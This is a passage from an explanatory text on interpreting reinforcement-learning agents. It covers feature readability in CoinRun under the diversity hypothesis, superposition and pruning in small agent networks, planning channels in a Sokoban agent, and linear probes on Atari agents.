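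To find features, the team first asked which activations in a hidden layer raised or lowered the value estimate. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for a picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives a crude answer, but the gradient can change as the activation grows. The method of integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from zero:

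$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the value minus the baseline. If the value is 0.95 and the baseline is 0.90, the entries add up to 0.05, perhaps with +0.07 at a coin and −0.02 at a buzzsaw.

The team computed these attributions for a few thousand pictures from the agent's play. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few combinations of channels that together reproduce most of the attributions. Most combinations were close to single channels. To see what each combination responded to, the team looked at the parts of real game pictures that activated it most.

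Several features had obvious meanings. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and one to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the agent's own character. Hilton and colleagues could use these features to explain many of the agent's individual mistakes. In one failed level, an enemy hid a buzzsaw by passing in front of it, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted into the saw. In another, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. They picked these examples by hand, but when they edited the network's weights to remove two of the features, the agent began to run into the corresponding obstacles, which showed that those features affected its behaviour.

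Nearly all the readable features were in the third of the five convolutional layers, partly because of the design. The team had started with 12 convolutional layers, and cutting these to five concentrated the object detectors in one layer. More surprisingly, that layer located objects, whose arrangement is what CoinRun randomises.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues generalised this into their diversity hypothesis. According to it, a network will usually form readable features for a level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do. Levels of abstraction include small patterns of pixels, whole objects, and the rules by which objects interact.

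The "only if" half rests on an argument about which features training favours. People find a feature readable when it is general, such as one that detects coins wherever they appear. Suppose an agent trains on only 100 levels, and one of them has a certain cloud 40 steps before the coin. A detector for that cloud then predicts the reward as well as a coin detector would, so training doesn't favour the coin detector. With 100,000 levels, memorising clouds is much harder than learning to recognise coins.

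The "if" half is weaker, and the team did not mean it strictly. A game could vary the sky's colour endlessly without producing a readable feature for it, because the colour does not affect the reward. They expect this half to hold often in practice, because they think a lack of diversity usually keeps networks from generalising.

The hypothesis fits the other layers of the CoinRun network. The game draws its objects from a small set of sprites (fixed pictures), and the early layers seemed mostly to contain memorised colour patterns that distinguish one sprite from another. The game also has few rules, which never change, and the late layers contained mixtures of object combinations that the team could not decipher. But the team formed the hypothesis by looking at this network, so the fit is not independent evidence.

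### From 100 levels to 100,000

For a better test, Hilton and colleagues trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. They extracted eight features from each network, and two researchers independently judged how readable the features were. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense. For instance, a feature for background objects should have no effect. The table gives the range and average of the four scores for each number of levels.

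| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

All the networks succeeded more than 99% of the time on their own training levels. The differences in how they worked showed up only on unseen levels and in their features.

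In the network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

The scoring was rough. At 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the first network's features readable and the other rated only 9% readable. The researchers weren't told the number of levels, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value curve was. They also found the work tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues call these results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". These flaws probably exaggerated the trend, but they would not easily produce a rise from 14% to 84% in which every score at 100,000 levels was higher than every score at 100.

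All of these networks learned with PPO from data produced by their own changing behaviour, and were rewarded only at the end of a level. They differed only in how many levels they trained on. A network can therefore form readable features through reinforcement learning, but few may form if the environment is narrow. The experiment included no supervised network, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning itself also affects how readable the features are.

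It also leaves open why diversity has this effect. The team suspects that diversity forces the network to generalise, and that general features are the readable ones. But when the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, completion of unseen levels rose by about 11 percentage points and the readability scores did not rise. A cleaner test would use agents that generalise better from the same levels. Igl and colleagues produced such agents by repeatedly copying the policy into a fresh network, training on 500 levels per game. If generalisation makes features readable, their agents should have more readable features than plain PPO agents trained on the same levels, but nobody appears to have checked this.

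### Synthesised images and visual shortcuts

A popular way to study a neuron in an image classifier is to synthesise a picture that excites it. The researcher starts from random noise $x$ and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the neuron's activation $a(x)$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Gradient-based feature visualisation works well on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, but on the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first.

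Hilton and colleagues tried several ways to repair the method, but none noticeably improved the pictures. They shifted the image by random amounts between steps, so that only robust patterns would survive. They penalised extreme colours, which shrank the areas with those colours but didn't make the pictures clearer. They maximised combinations of channels instead of single ones. They also retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites, added noise to its observations, and briefly tried training it on deliberately misleading images.

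The same channels had clear meanings when the team looked at real game pictures that activated them, so the agent did have readable features that gradient ascent failed to show. The team attributes this failure to how little vision CoinRun requires. A buzzsaw always consists of the same pixels, so a neuron can detect it from a few grey pixels in the right arrangement. This shortcut is almost perfectly reliable within the game. But gradient ascent searches all possible images, and most images that contain the right few pixels look nothing like a buzzsaw.

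In one example image, only ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution to the value estimate, which supports the idea that the network identifies objects from a few pixels.

The failed repairs fit the diversity hypothesis less well. Random sprites made the game's pixels more diverse, but the synthesised images got no better. Hilton and colleagues respond that diversity may need to be judged against what the task requires, since an agent could still have found shortcuts among the new sprites. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because whenever extra variety fails to produce readable features, one can reply that it was the wrong kind. The team lists precise definitions of "interpretable feature" and "level of abstraction" among the open questions. Until someone supplies these, the hypothesis is clearest when diversity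 means the number of levels, as in the CoinRun test.

Limited variety can also make a readable feature misleading. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result. In the second case, an attribution map would show the wall lowering the value estimate, although walls don't harm the agent. Hilton and colleagues suggest that such correlations explain why some of their attributions had the wrong sign.

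### A supervised network on the same pictures

If narrow data cause these problems, a supervised network trained on CoinRun pictures should have them too. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) comes closest to testing this. Filan trained networks to predict the reward for each step from the pictures just before and after it. The reward was 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. He used a fixed set of roughly one million picture pairs from recorded episodes of a trained agent. His two main networks had mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

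Filan then synthesised pictures to maximise the predicted reward. They showed high-contrast shapes that changed from pink to cyan between the first picture and the second, but no recognisable coin or character. The network predicted an average reward of about 700 for them, though the reward for a real step is never more than 10. Even for random pixels, one network predicted an average reward of 7 and the other predicted 40.

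The networks also failed on more natural pictures. Filan edited 16 real examples so that the coin hung above the character, which jumped up to reach it. The correct reward was still 10, but the networks' average predictions were 0.15 and 0.3. They had evidently learned something that coincides with reaching the coin in ordinary play, rather than the general idea of reaching it.

Filan's results show that feature visualisation can fail even on a network trained without reinforcement learning, but his networks may still have had object detectors. He synthesised pictures for the output, whereas Hilton and colleagues found readable features in a middle layer by looking at real game pictures. His networks also had many more channels and were trained on a different task.

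Filan's probes show why a negative result on one game needs a control. He trained them to read the distance between character and coin from the activations. On pictures in which the coin was visible, the best probe of the first network had a squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average, so the network represented the distance only roughly. He then trained other networks on pictures of six coloured dots in random positions, where the correct answer was the average distance between dots of the same colour. These pictures varied in the respect that mattered, but the best probe again removed only about half of the error (0.024 compared with 0.050). The dot networks were not very accurate themselves, which may explain part of this. Either way, narrow data cannot be the whole reason for the weak probes on CoinRun.

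Filan's more radical conclusion from his failures is that the assumption that networks represent comprehensible features as directions in their activations may be wrong, and researchers may need a different approach. His own networks give some support for this, but as a general claim it conflicts with the CoinRun agent, where removing the direction for buzzsaws made the agent collide with them.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large study in which people judged single units of image networks. Neither larger datasets nor larger models made the units easier to interpret, so more data does not always give more readable features. This is compatible with the diversity hypothesis, because a larger collection of photographs need not be more varied in ways that matter to the task. Photograph collections may also be past the point where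 more variety helps. In CoinRun, readability scores levelled off after 30,000 levels.

A direct test would be to train two supervised networks to copy a good CoinRun agent's actions, one on pictures from 100 levels and the other on pictures from 100,000, and then score their features as Hilton and colleagues did. If the first network had as few readable features as the agent trained on 100 levels, the difficulty would come from the data. Hilton and colleagues have released their trained networks, including the agents trained on each number of levels, so the agents needed for this test already exist.

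### Narrow experience in other agents

Many well-known agents learned in environments closer to the 100-level version of CoinRun than to the full game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the ProcGen games, describes an experiment that roughly imitates training on Atari. The agents played a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first, and rarely got beyond the twentieth. They became competent at the early levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Under the diversity hypothesis, agents trained this way should have few readable features.

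The evidence from Atari is mixed. For *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) collected agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games. Some agents had edge detectors in their first layers, as image classifiers do, but these were never as crisp as those in the classifiers. Such and colleagues suggest that this may be because Atari games are less visually complex than photographs, which resembles the later explanation for CoinRun.

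Some agents trained on these narrow games do have readable features. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, one neuron of an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of Q-learning, responded to submarines. For Rainbow, another descendant of DQN, an image synthesised to maximise an output neuron seemed to show the seabed and the positions of submarines. The same method produced nothing readable for DQN's outputs on the same game. The comparison is limited because it shows one representative run of each algorithm and the outputs have different meanings. DQN's output estimates a return, while Rainbow's gives the probability that the return falls in a particular range. Still, the result suggests that the algorithm and the form of the output matter as well as the game.

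The agent's own behaviour also determines how varied its data are. Such and colleagues found that, in Seaquest, agents trained by an evolutionary method settled into the same poor strategy as agents trained by an actor-critic method, and saw similar situations. Ape-X agents reached a different part of the game. The evolutionary agents had no submarine neuron that the team could find. This may be due to the training method, but those agents also had different experience from the Ape-X agents. A supervised network gets whatever variety its developers put into the dataset. An agent can train in a varied world and still see little of it, because it stops exploring once it has a strategy that earns reward. Narrow data are therefore partly a problem of reinforcement learning, even if a narrow dataset would harm a supervised network just as much.

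Recent studies of agents have not tested the hypothesis properly. *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), a student project, applied sparse autoencoders to agents for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. It found fewer interpretable features than expected and more dictionary entries that never became active. The hypothesis predicts this result for a game with a few fixed mazes, but a poorly fitted autoencoder could also produce it. Only a comparison with a more varied game could distinguish between these explanations.

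*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five agents on CoinRun, some of which received an extra reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict. Pandev reports that heat maps for one of these curious agents came to focus on platform edges and collectable objects, while those for DQN remained diffuse. The curious agent also encountered more varied situations, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 4.91 against 3.73 for DQN. This would fit the idea that broader experience produces more readable features, but all five agents trained on just ten levels for a million steps, a two-thousandth of the training that Hilton's agent received, and DQN hardly learned to play. Pandev also scored the quality of the agents' representations using a separate autoencoder trained on the pictures each agent had collected, so those scores measure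 what the agents saw and not the features inside their networks.

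## Does a small network make an agent easier or harder to read?

Agents for simple games usually have small networks. The five convolutional layers of the CoinRun network have 144 channels in total, few enough for a researcher to look at every one. A small network also has fewer connections to trace. But if it has to represent as many things as a large one, each neuron has to represent several of them, and a neuron that represents five things is harder to describe than five neurons that represent one thing each.

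Nanda advised newcomers to look for the smallest network that still performs the task, but warned that small networks might be harder to interpret because they have more superposition. He tentatively believed that small language models had proved easier to interpret than large ones, and small image models harder.

Whether a small network can perform the task also depends on how hard the test levels are. Taufeeque and colleagues compare their Sokoban agent, which runs three recurrent layers three times per move, with a reduced version that runs one layer once. The reduced agent seems to work on ordinary levels, solving 89% against the full agent's 99%. But it solves only 28% of medium-difficulty levels against 77%, and 8% of hard ones against 43%. A researcher who studied the smaller agent because it was simpler would miss whatever the larger one does on those harder levels.

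### When features overlap

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains overlapping features with small networks that squeeze a list of features $f$ into fewer neurons $x$ and then try to recover it:

$$x = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

With three features, two neurons and $b = 0$, the columns of $W$ can be three arrows of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings before the ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the features perfectly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, they each come out at 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference.

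Whether superposition helps depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active in 1% of situations, independently of one another, two or more are active together in about 0.03% of situations. If each is active half the time, that rises to 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says superposition requires sparse features and some tolerance for interference, and concludes that rare features are the most likely to overlap. In an agent, these could include the detector for a rare emergency. Training separates such a feature cleanly only if mistakes about it reduce the agent's reward enough.

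Few researchers have measured how much superposition agents have. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that could be used for this. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with $N$ neurons and compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary entry. The effective number of features and the degree of superposition are then

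$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four entries have equal shares of the activation, $F = 4$, so a layer of two neurons has $\psi = 2$. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6 and $\psi$ is about 1.3.

In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, Bereska and colleagues found no superposition ($\psi$ at or below 1), probably because the inputs were not sparse. Some game agents may resemble these networks, since in a game with few kinds of object, most are visible most of the time. They also found that a shortage of neurons does not always increase superposition. When they trained image classifiers on deliberately misleading inputs, those with a hard task or little capacity ended up with fewer effective features. A small network may therefore drop some features instead of storing them in superposition.

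These results come from supervised networks. On an agent, the measure would depend on which states were recorded, as the dormancy score does. Rare features would barely affect it, although they are the most likely to share neurons.

### Three other kinds of reuse

The coin detector in the CoinRun agent also responds strongly to the speed square in the top left corner when that square is white, which means the character is moving right at full speed. The two signals never interfere, although their sharing a channel can look like superposition. They occur at different positions in the channel's map, since the coin is always ahead of the character and never appears in the left half of the picture. The later layers have separate weights for each position, so they can distinguish the two signals.

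Someone who labels the channel by collecting the picture fragments that activate it most, regardless of position, may see mostly coins or a puzzling mixture of coins and white squares. Hilton and colleagues therefore fixed each position in turn and looked for the game picture that activated the channel most strongly there. Anyone who edits the network must also account for position, since removing the channel everywhere would remove information about speed as well as coins. This double use comes from the fixed layout of the game screen. A supervised network trained on the same screens could develop it too, though photographs seldom have such a layout.

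Reuse also occurs because the policy and the value estimate share layers. In the CoinRun network, they share every layer except the last. If a coin comes into view across flat ground, the value estimate rises, but the agent would have run to the right anyway, so the coin feature hardly affects the policy. Hilton and colleagues found their features through attribution to the value estimate, which shows what affects the agent's prediction of success but not necessarily its choice of action. This problem is more specific to reinforcement learning, because actor-critic methods need both outputs, though a supervised network with two outputs would have it too.

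Finally, a network can apply the same weights several times within one decision. The Sokoban agent runs its three layers three times, which gives it nine layers of computation with only three layers of weights. This leaves far fewer weights to explain, but the meaning of an activation can depend on the pass. For example, some of the agent's channels contain the next move across the whole board only on the last pass.

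### Large agents with capacity to spare

If agents' networks were crowded, removing most of their weights should ruin them. Experiments with pruning, which means deleting weights, often find the opposite. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, trained Q-learning agents on Atari games and gradually deleted the weights closest to zero. The deleted share at any time was

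$$s(u) = s_F\big(1 - (1-u)^3\big)$$

where $s_F$ is the final share and $u$ rises from 0 to 1 between 20% and 80% of the way through training. With $s_F = 95\%$, about 83% of the weights are gone at the halfway point.

The team tested a 15-layer network and wider versions of it. In a DQN agent with convolutional layers three times as wide, deleting 90% or 95% of the weights raised the average score on 15 games by 33%, and deleting 99% did not lower it. The best pruned DQN agents scored nearly 60% higher than the original network, and the best pruned Rainbow agents scored 50% higher. Without pruning, widening the network made both agents steadily worse.

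Pruning 95% of the weights from a convolutional layer that has been tripled in width still leaves a little under half as many as the original layer had, because tripling the width multiplies the number of weights by roughly nine. Pruning improved DQN's older, smaller network only a little, and it did not improve agents limited to 100,000 steps of experience. In tests on simulated robots with an actor-critic method, it helped in two of five tasks. It also helped agents that trained on a fixed recording of play, so self-collected data cannot be the only reason that agents have more weights than they need.

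Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a cruder method, deleting weights at random before training and never restoring them. In difficult tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid walk or a simulated dog run, a network of about 109 million weights did better the more they deleted, with returns up to 40% higher than without deletion. The default network of about 4.5 million weights improved modestly when they deleted a small share of its weights and became much worse when they deleted a large share. Even after losing 90% of its weights, the large network still had more than twice as many as the default one started with.

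So the spare capacity is mostly in networks that are large for their task, and researchers cannot assume that an agent of ordinary size has room for one feature per neuron. Even the weights that pruning deleted had apparently helped during training, although the finished agent did not need them. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues reset the connections that survived pruning to their original starting weights and trained this thin network alone, it did worse than both the pruned network and the unpruned one.

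These findings are compatible with superposition, which concerns the number of features per neuron. Pruning removes weights, and an agent can lose 95% of them and still keep every neuron. Both teams also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. In a humanoid task, Ma and colleagues found that effective rank fell when they enlarged the unpruned network from 4.5 million to 109 million weights, and rose when they deleted weights. The large network had more neurons, but its activations varied in fewer directions, so it had little need for superposition.

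The agent's neurons could still be hard to read. Bereska and colleagues note that, even without superposition, neurons can respond to several things if the features do not line up with single neurons. For example, if a network has four neurons and represents only two features, each neuron could respond to a different mix of the two.

Pruning could therefore make an agent easier or harder to read. A neuron that loses 95% of its 512 inputs has only about 26 connections left to trace. But the higher effective rank suggests the activations contain more to explain. Neither team examined what the surviving neurons respond to. Rating how readable the features are in a pruned and an unpruned agent with equal game scores would show which effect is larger.

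The pruning studies also help explain why so many agents are small. Larger supervised models reliably perform better, as Ma and colleagues point out, whereas larger agents often perform worse unless their developers take special measures. Agents are therefore small partly because of reinforcement learning, though small size would affect interpretation in the same way in a supervised network.

### An agent that plans on a grid

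Researchers have explained the Sokoban agent's small network in unusual detail. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network has three recurrent layers, which keep their activations from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, for a total of 96, and each channel has one activation for each square of the board.

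In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent of this type plans, even though it was given neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. For each square, they trained probes to predict which way the next box to leave it would be pushed, or that no box would leave. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct labels depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the team had to let each episode finish before labelling its states.

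A 160-parameter probe that read only the 32 activations at a square in one layer did far better than a probe that read the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved it, so the information about a square was stored at the matching position in the network. When the team made the agent wait for five moves at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still computing them.

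Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along that route. When the change targeted the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. When it targeted a box's path, the figure was 56–81%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of cases in the first test and 4–32% in the second.

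Taufeeque and colleagues studied a separately trained agent and found they didn't need probes, because single channels already contained the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into labeled groups. To test the labels, they altered channels in 10,000 situations and counted how often this made the agent take a different action of their choosing.

| Channels | Number | What they mark | Successful interventions |
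|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will be pushed in one direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions | – |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, across the whole board | 99.7% |
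| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | No pattern found | – |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which the team calls path channels. Each direction has several, partly because the network needs to store plans for different times. Suppose one box will be pushed to the right across a square, and another box will later be pushed down from the same square. A short-term channel marks the push to the right, which is less than about ten steps away, while a long-term channel marks the later downward push. Once the first box has passed, the plan for the second push moves into a short-term channel.

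### How the network drops a blocked path

The following board is much simpler than a real level. Open floor surrounds these nine squares, so the agent can get behind the box.

| A: box | B | C: wall |
|---|---|---|
| D | E: wall | F: wall |
| G | H | I: target |

The shortest solution is to push the box down from A and D, then right from G and H. In the finished plan, the box-down channel is active at A and D, and the box-right channel at G and H.

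The network starts with fragments, which its kernels (small filters like those in the CoinRun network) produce in response to the objects in the picture. The kernels activate box-right and box-down at A, where the box is, and box-right at H, because pushing right from there would reach the target.

Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments by one square at a time. A forward kernel copies box-right from A to B and box-down from A to D. A backward kernel copies box-right from H to G, so the plan grows from the target as well as from the box. Weaker turn kernels let a path change direction when it can't go straight on. Where two directions compete for the same square, each inhibits the other and the stronger one usually wins.

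Suppose that box-right is slightly stronger at A, so the network at first favours the route that leads to the wall. Walls produce negative activations in the path channels. A simplified rule for the box-right value $r$ at position $i$ in the top row is

$$r_i' = r_i + w\,(r_{i-1} + r_{i+1})$$

The term with $r_{i-1}$ is the forward kernel and the one with $r_{i+1}$ is the backward kernel. With invented values of 0.6 at A, 0.5 at B, −2 at the wall and $w = 0.5$, the new value at B is $0.5 + 0.3 - 1 = -0.2$. The backward kernel has passed the wall's negative value from C back to B. After a few more passes, box-right is negative at A too, so it no longer inhibits box-down, which takes over. The path from the box then joins the path from the target at G. The actual network has gates and many more channels, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe the same mechanism in its weights.

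They also tested it on a 20 by 20 level where the network first explored a dead end. When they changed the negative activations at the wall to positive ones, the network planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated this in situations, taken from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The change preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The team attributes the lower figure to other functions of negative values in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test without those cases.

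### How much of the agent this explains

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the channels' memory at each step by setting their previous values to zero and recomputing them from a single observation. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6% relative to the intact network, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

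This is good evidence that the plan is mainly in the path channels, but weaker evidence that the 21 unlabeled channels are "not very useful", as the team describes them. The test erased only the information channels carried over from earlier steps, so the 10.5% could understate the importance of a channel whose effect occurs within a single step.

The highest intervention scores, 98.9% and 99.7%, come from channels just before the output, where a change is likely to alter the action, so the 86.3% for box-movement channels is more informative about the plan. Agent-movement channels scored only 53.2%, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to these channels having no influence while the agent is pushing a box. Probes scored lower than the channels in both cases, with 82.5% for box movement and 20.7% for agent movement. The researchers say the probes also gave weight to channels that merely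 correlate with the plan.

The distinction between labelled and unlabelled channels is blurry. The team predicted each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the agent's later moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. These correlations are lower limits, because a linear prediction misses rejected plans and gradual changes. Still, "combined path" evidently describes its channels much more loosely than "box right" does.

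The explanation also predicts odd behaviour, which is a stronger argument for it. If paths grow one square at a time and the network takes the first to connect, it should sometimes choose a longer route that gets a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares and gave the network partial plans, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer route. They also noticed that plans fade with distance on boards larger than those used in training. The agent had failed on all zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but multiplying the weights that update the plan by 1.2 let it solve levels of up to 25 by 25.

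The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then returns to the first, and the team does not know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can also change the plan it chooses, for no apparent reason.

The main findings also appeared in other training runs. In four more networks with different random starting weights, an automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 plan channels, compared with 38 in the original. The method had missed or mislabelled some of the channels that the team had identified by hand. All four networks had plan extension kernels, and most showed the competition between directions. But all five networks had the same architecture and played the same game, so the replication is not evidence about other kinds of agent.

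### What made this agent readable

The agent is readable in large part because of its architecture. Each channel is a map of the board, so a researcher can lay the activations over the level and see a path. Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two, and some mark a planned move with a negative value, but the team could correct for this. The network also reuses its weights. One kernel extends plans at every square and on every pass, so explaining that kernel explains much of the computation. An architecture that processed the board as one long list of numbers would have neither advantage.

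Sokoban also made the agents easier to interpret. A box can move in only four directions, and the result of a push depends on the neighbouring squares, so Bush and colleagues could guess in advance which concepts a planning network would need. Nobody has a comparably short list of concepts for a robot arm or a negotiation in text. Sokoban also has few separate things to represent relative to 96 channels, which may have kept superposition low, though neither team measured it. The agent of Taufeeque and colleagues had trained on 900,000 levels, so it also meets the condition of the diversity hypothesis.

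Taufeeque and colleagues could describe this network in detail even though the agent was trained with reinforcement learning, using an actor-critic method and learning from its own changing experience over two billion steps. They believe their description is the most detailed yet of any network of this complexity, including supervised ones. The network's small size made a complete inspection possible, but size alone would not have been enough, since the CoinRun network is also small and its late layers remained undeciphered.

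How far the result generalizes is still mostly unknown. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a non-recurrent convolutional network and in a recurrent agent for a small version of Pac-Man, but both games take place on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, or a recurrent network without spatial maps, might learn a different algorithm even for Sokoban. The most direct test would be to train such a network on the same levels. If it solved them equally well but its plan could not be read from single channels, the readability would have come from the map-like architecture rather than the game.

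## Where do the concepts to look for come from?

The concepts to look for in an agent are rarely as few and obvious as they are in Sokoban. An image classifier's training set names its classes, so a researcher who wants to know whether the network recognises dogs already has thousands of pictures labelled "dog". A language model learns from text, which contains words for many concepts. An Atari agent learns from pictures, the numbers that encode its joystick actions, and changes in the score. When it receives a reward of 1 in Pong, nothing in its data labels the ball or the paddle, or indicates that the opponent was too slow.

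Many concepts relevant to an agent also extend over time. A person can recognize a dog in a single photograph, but needs to see the frames before and after to tell whether a game character is retreating. Someone who labels such concepts by hand has to watch hours of play.

### A probe for a video game

To probe an agent for a concept, a researcher needs a set of states, a label for each state, and a control for information present in the raw input. If a ball is visible, its position is already in the pixels, and even an untrained network preserves some of that information.

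*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) takes its labels from the game console's memory. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, in which the games' programmers stored values such as each object's position and the current room number. Using annotated versions of the games' code, the team worked out which byte holds which value. They identified 308 variables in 22 games, so a program can label every frame.

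Suppose we want to know whether a network represents the horizontal position of the ball in Pong. We first collect frames from play that includes some random actions, so that the frames vary. For each frame we store the network's activations $h$ (256 numbers in this study) and the byte $y$ that holds the ball's position. We then freeze the network and fit a linear classifier with one set of weights for each of the 256 values that a byte can take:

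$$P(y = k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

Anand and colleagues fitted each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 different ones. They left out variables that hardly change, because a probe can predict those by always giving the same answer. They scored each probe by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the probe finds. The table shows the average score over each game's variables, on frames from random play.

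| What the probe reads | Pong | Breakout | All 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the commonest value) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| An untrained network | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| A network trained to compress and redraw the screen | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| A network trained to match parts of successive frames | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| A network trained on the labels themselves | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

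In Breakout, the redrawing network scored 0.57, only slightly above the untrained network's 0.51. One way to correct for this baseline is to measure how much of the gap between the untrained network and the one trained on labels a network closes. The redrawing network closes $(0.57 - 0.51)/(0.94 - 0.51)$, or 14%, while the frame-matching network closes 86%. Each concept also needs its own baseline, because across all games the untrained network scored only 0.19 for the positions of small objects such as balls, but 0.58 for scores, clocks and other displays.

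These networks all learned without rewards, so none was an agent, but the study's labels and method are still useful here. Simulators even give agents an advantage over image classifiers, because researchers can read what is in a simulated scene from the computer's memory, which they can't do with a photograph.

But the memory holds only what the programmers needed to store. It contains the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle, but no entry for "the opponent can't reach this ball". A researcher could calculate whether this is true from positions and speeds, but would have to think of the concept first. Labels for an agent's plans have to come from its later behaviour, as they did for the Sokoban probes.

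Chess offers a richer supply of ready-made concepts. The chess engine Stockfish long judged positions with hand-written formulas for ideas that players use, such as king safety and space, so a program can label as many positions as a researcher wants. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's trained network. Many of them became predictable around the time its knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its objective favoured human-like play, so an agent that teaches itself can still arrive at concepts that people have named. The accuracy of these predictions doesn't show how much of the network's computation those concepts explain.

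### What reward leaves out

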